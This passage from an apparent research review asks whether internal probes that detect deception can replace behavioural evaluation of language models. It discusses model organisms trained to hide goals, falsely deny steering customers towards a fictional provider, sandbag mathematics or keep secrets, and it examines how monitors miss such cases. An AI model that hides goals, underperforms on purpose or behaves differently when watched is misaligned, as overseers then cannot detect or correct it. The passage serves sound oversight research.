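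*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several such comparisons and finds that internal access has helped less than hoped when the transcript already contains enough to answer the question. It also mentions that an internal tool may seem to help only because it gets the model to reveal more in its text. In *AuditBench*, where the text-based tools did best, the most useful internal tools included one that pushed the model's activations towards confessing. If evaluators detect the disposition by reading a confession in the text, the internal tool has improved the behavioural test rather than replaced it.

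### Conditions for replacement

The case for replacing behavioural evaluation with an internal signal would be much stronger if a detector met four testable conditions, but no published detector meets all of them.

To replace behavioural evaluation, a detector has to catch most cases of every kind that matters, at a fixed threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues come closest for hidden goals, but their results vary a lot between model organisms. The AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight, 81% and 83% on two that held a secret belief about the user's gender, and 63% on one that deliberately did badly in mathematics. von Klinski and colleagues report that their probe's AUROC never fell below 90.0% in role-play tests on three models. That is encouraging for role play, but AUROC does not measure the share of cases a detector catches at a fixed threshold. Natarajan and colleagues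 doubt that a single probe can cover all kinds of deception.

Results can vary even within one model. Hollinsworth's team trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the false denials when a business customer asked about the goal, but only 2% when a free user asked. Its false-positive rate was also 2%, so with free users it flagged false denials no more often than honest ones. The researchers suggest that the model "believes" it has no such goal when talking to a free user. An auditor who asked only as a free user would learn nothing from the low score, just like an evaluator who tested a sleeper agent without its trigger.

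The false-positive rate also has to be below the prevalence. If the prevalence is 2% and the sensitivity is 90%, the rate must be below 1.8% for at least half of the flagged models to be dangerous. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 160 harmless models with no false alarms, and no published study has tested nearly that many. For single transcripts, the published false-positive rates of 1% to 3% are far too high.

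Gao's tests show that a monitor with a good AUROC can still be unusable as an alarm. Gao tested monitors for four targets, none of them deception, and required each to catch 80% of real cases at thresholds certified for 5% and for 10% false alarms. None passed. In one set of tasks, the monitor had to predict whether an agent would obey malicious instructions planted in a tool's results. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 on single attempts, but at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that contained a harmful attempt. For two other monitors, thresholds meant to give at most 10% false alarms gave 19% and 20%. In another set of tasks, only 23 independent harmless cases were available, too few to certify any threshold. Gao notes that such limited data can't show that probes fail in general.

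The third condition is that the validation doesn't rest on behavioural labels. Otherwise it shows only that the detector works on cases behavioural methods could already find, whereas the detector's value lies in finding the cases they miss. Cooney and colleagues describe this circularity in testing lie detectors. Researchers need a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it says, but demonstrating the belief is itself a form of lie detection. They can therefore use only lies that another method can already expose in at least one setting.

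Labels based on what a model was trained to do partly avoid this problem, and Hollinsworth and colleagues use them for hidden goals. But they also used the model's written reasoning to decide which denials to keep. When their probe failed on the model that underperformed in mathematics, they concluded after several further experiments that the label was probably wrong, because the model may not have believed it had the goal in that context. Adding an example of the model underperforming to the context raised the AUROC from 63% to 93%. This explanation is plausible, but a developer who always blamed the label when it disagreed with the detector could never discover that the detector was wrong. A fair test also has to be blind. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns that probes and SAEs that succeed after the researchers know which models are sandbagging might not have succeeded before.

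The last condition is that the detector keeps working after further training. Cooney and colleagues asked the model "did you lie in the last message?" and used a probe to read its activations at the answer. The probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep a secret about the user's gender. It did worse on models trained to keep such secrets, and the researchers think the training itself may be responsible. They had refitted the probe for each of these models, so an outdated probe was not the cause. Hollinsworth and colleagues also fitted a separate probe to each model organism, so their good results don't show that a probe fitted before training would still work afterwards. A developer can check this by measuring both the old probe and a refitted one after every round of training. Neither team trained models to evade its detectors, which would be a harder test.

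Behavioural evaluation would fail some of these conditions too. Nobody knows its sensitivity to models that hide their dispositions during tests, and the 30% used above is only an assumption. But whatever the test's sensitivity, if it catches a model deleting someone's work or sabotaging a task, that harm is a reason to act regardless of what the model believed. A high probe score is a reason to act only if high scores reliably accompany harm, which still has to be shown with behavioural evidence.

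For now, a developer can reasonably act on an internal flag without waiting for behavioural confirmation if the action is easy to reverse and a missed case would be much worse than a false alarm. Using a low score to clear a model is much harder to justify. With the assumed sensitivity of 90%, a low score would reduce the probability of a dangerous disposition from 2% to 0.2%. If the true sensitivity were 30%, the probability would fall only to 1.5%.
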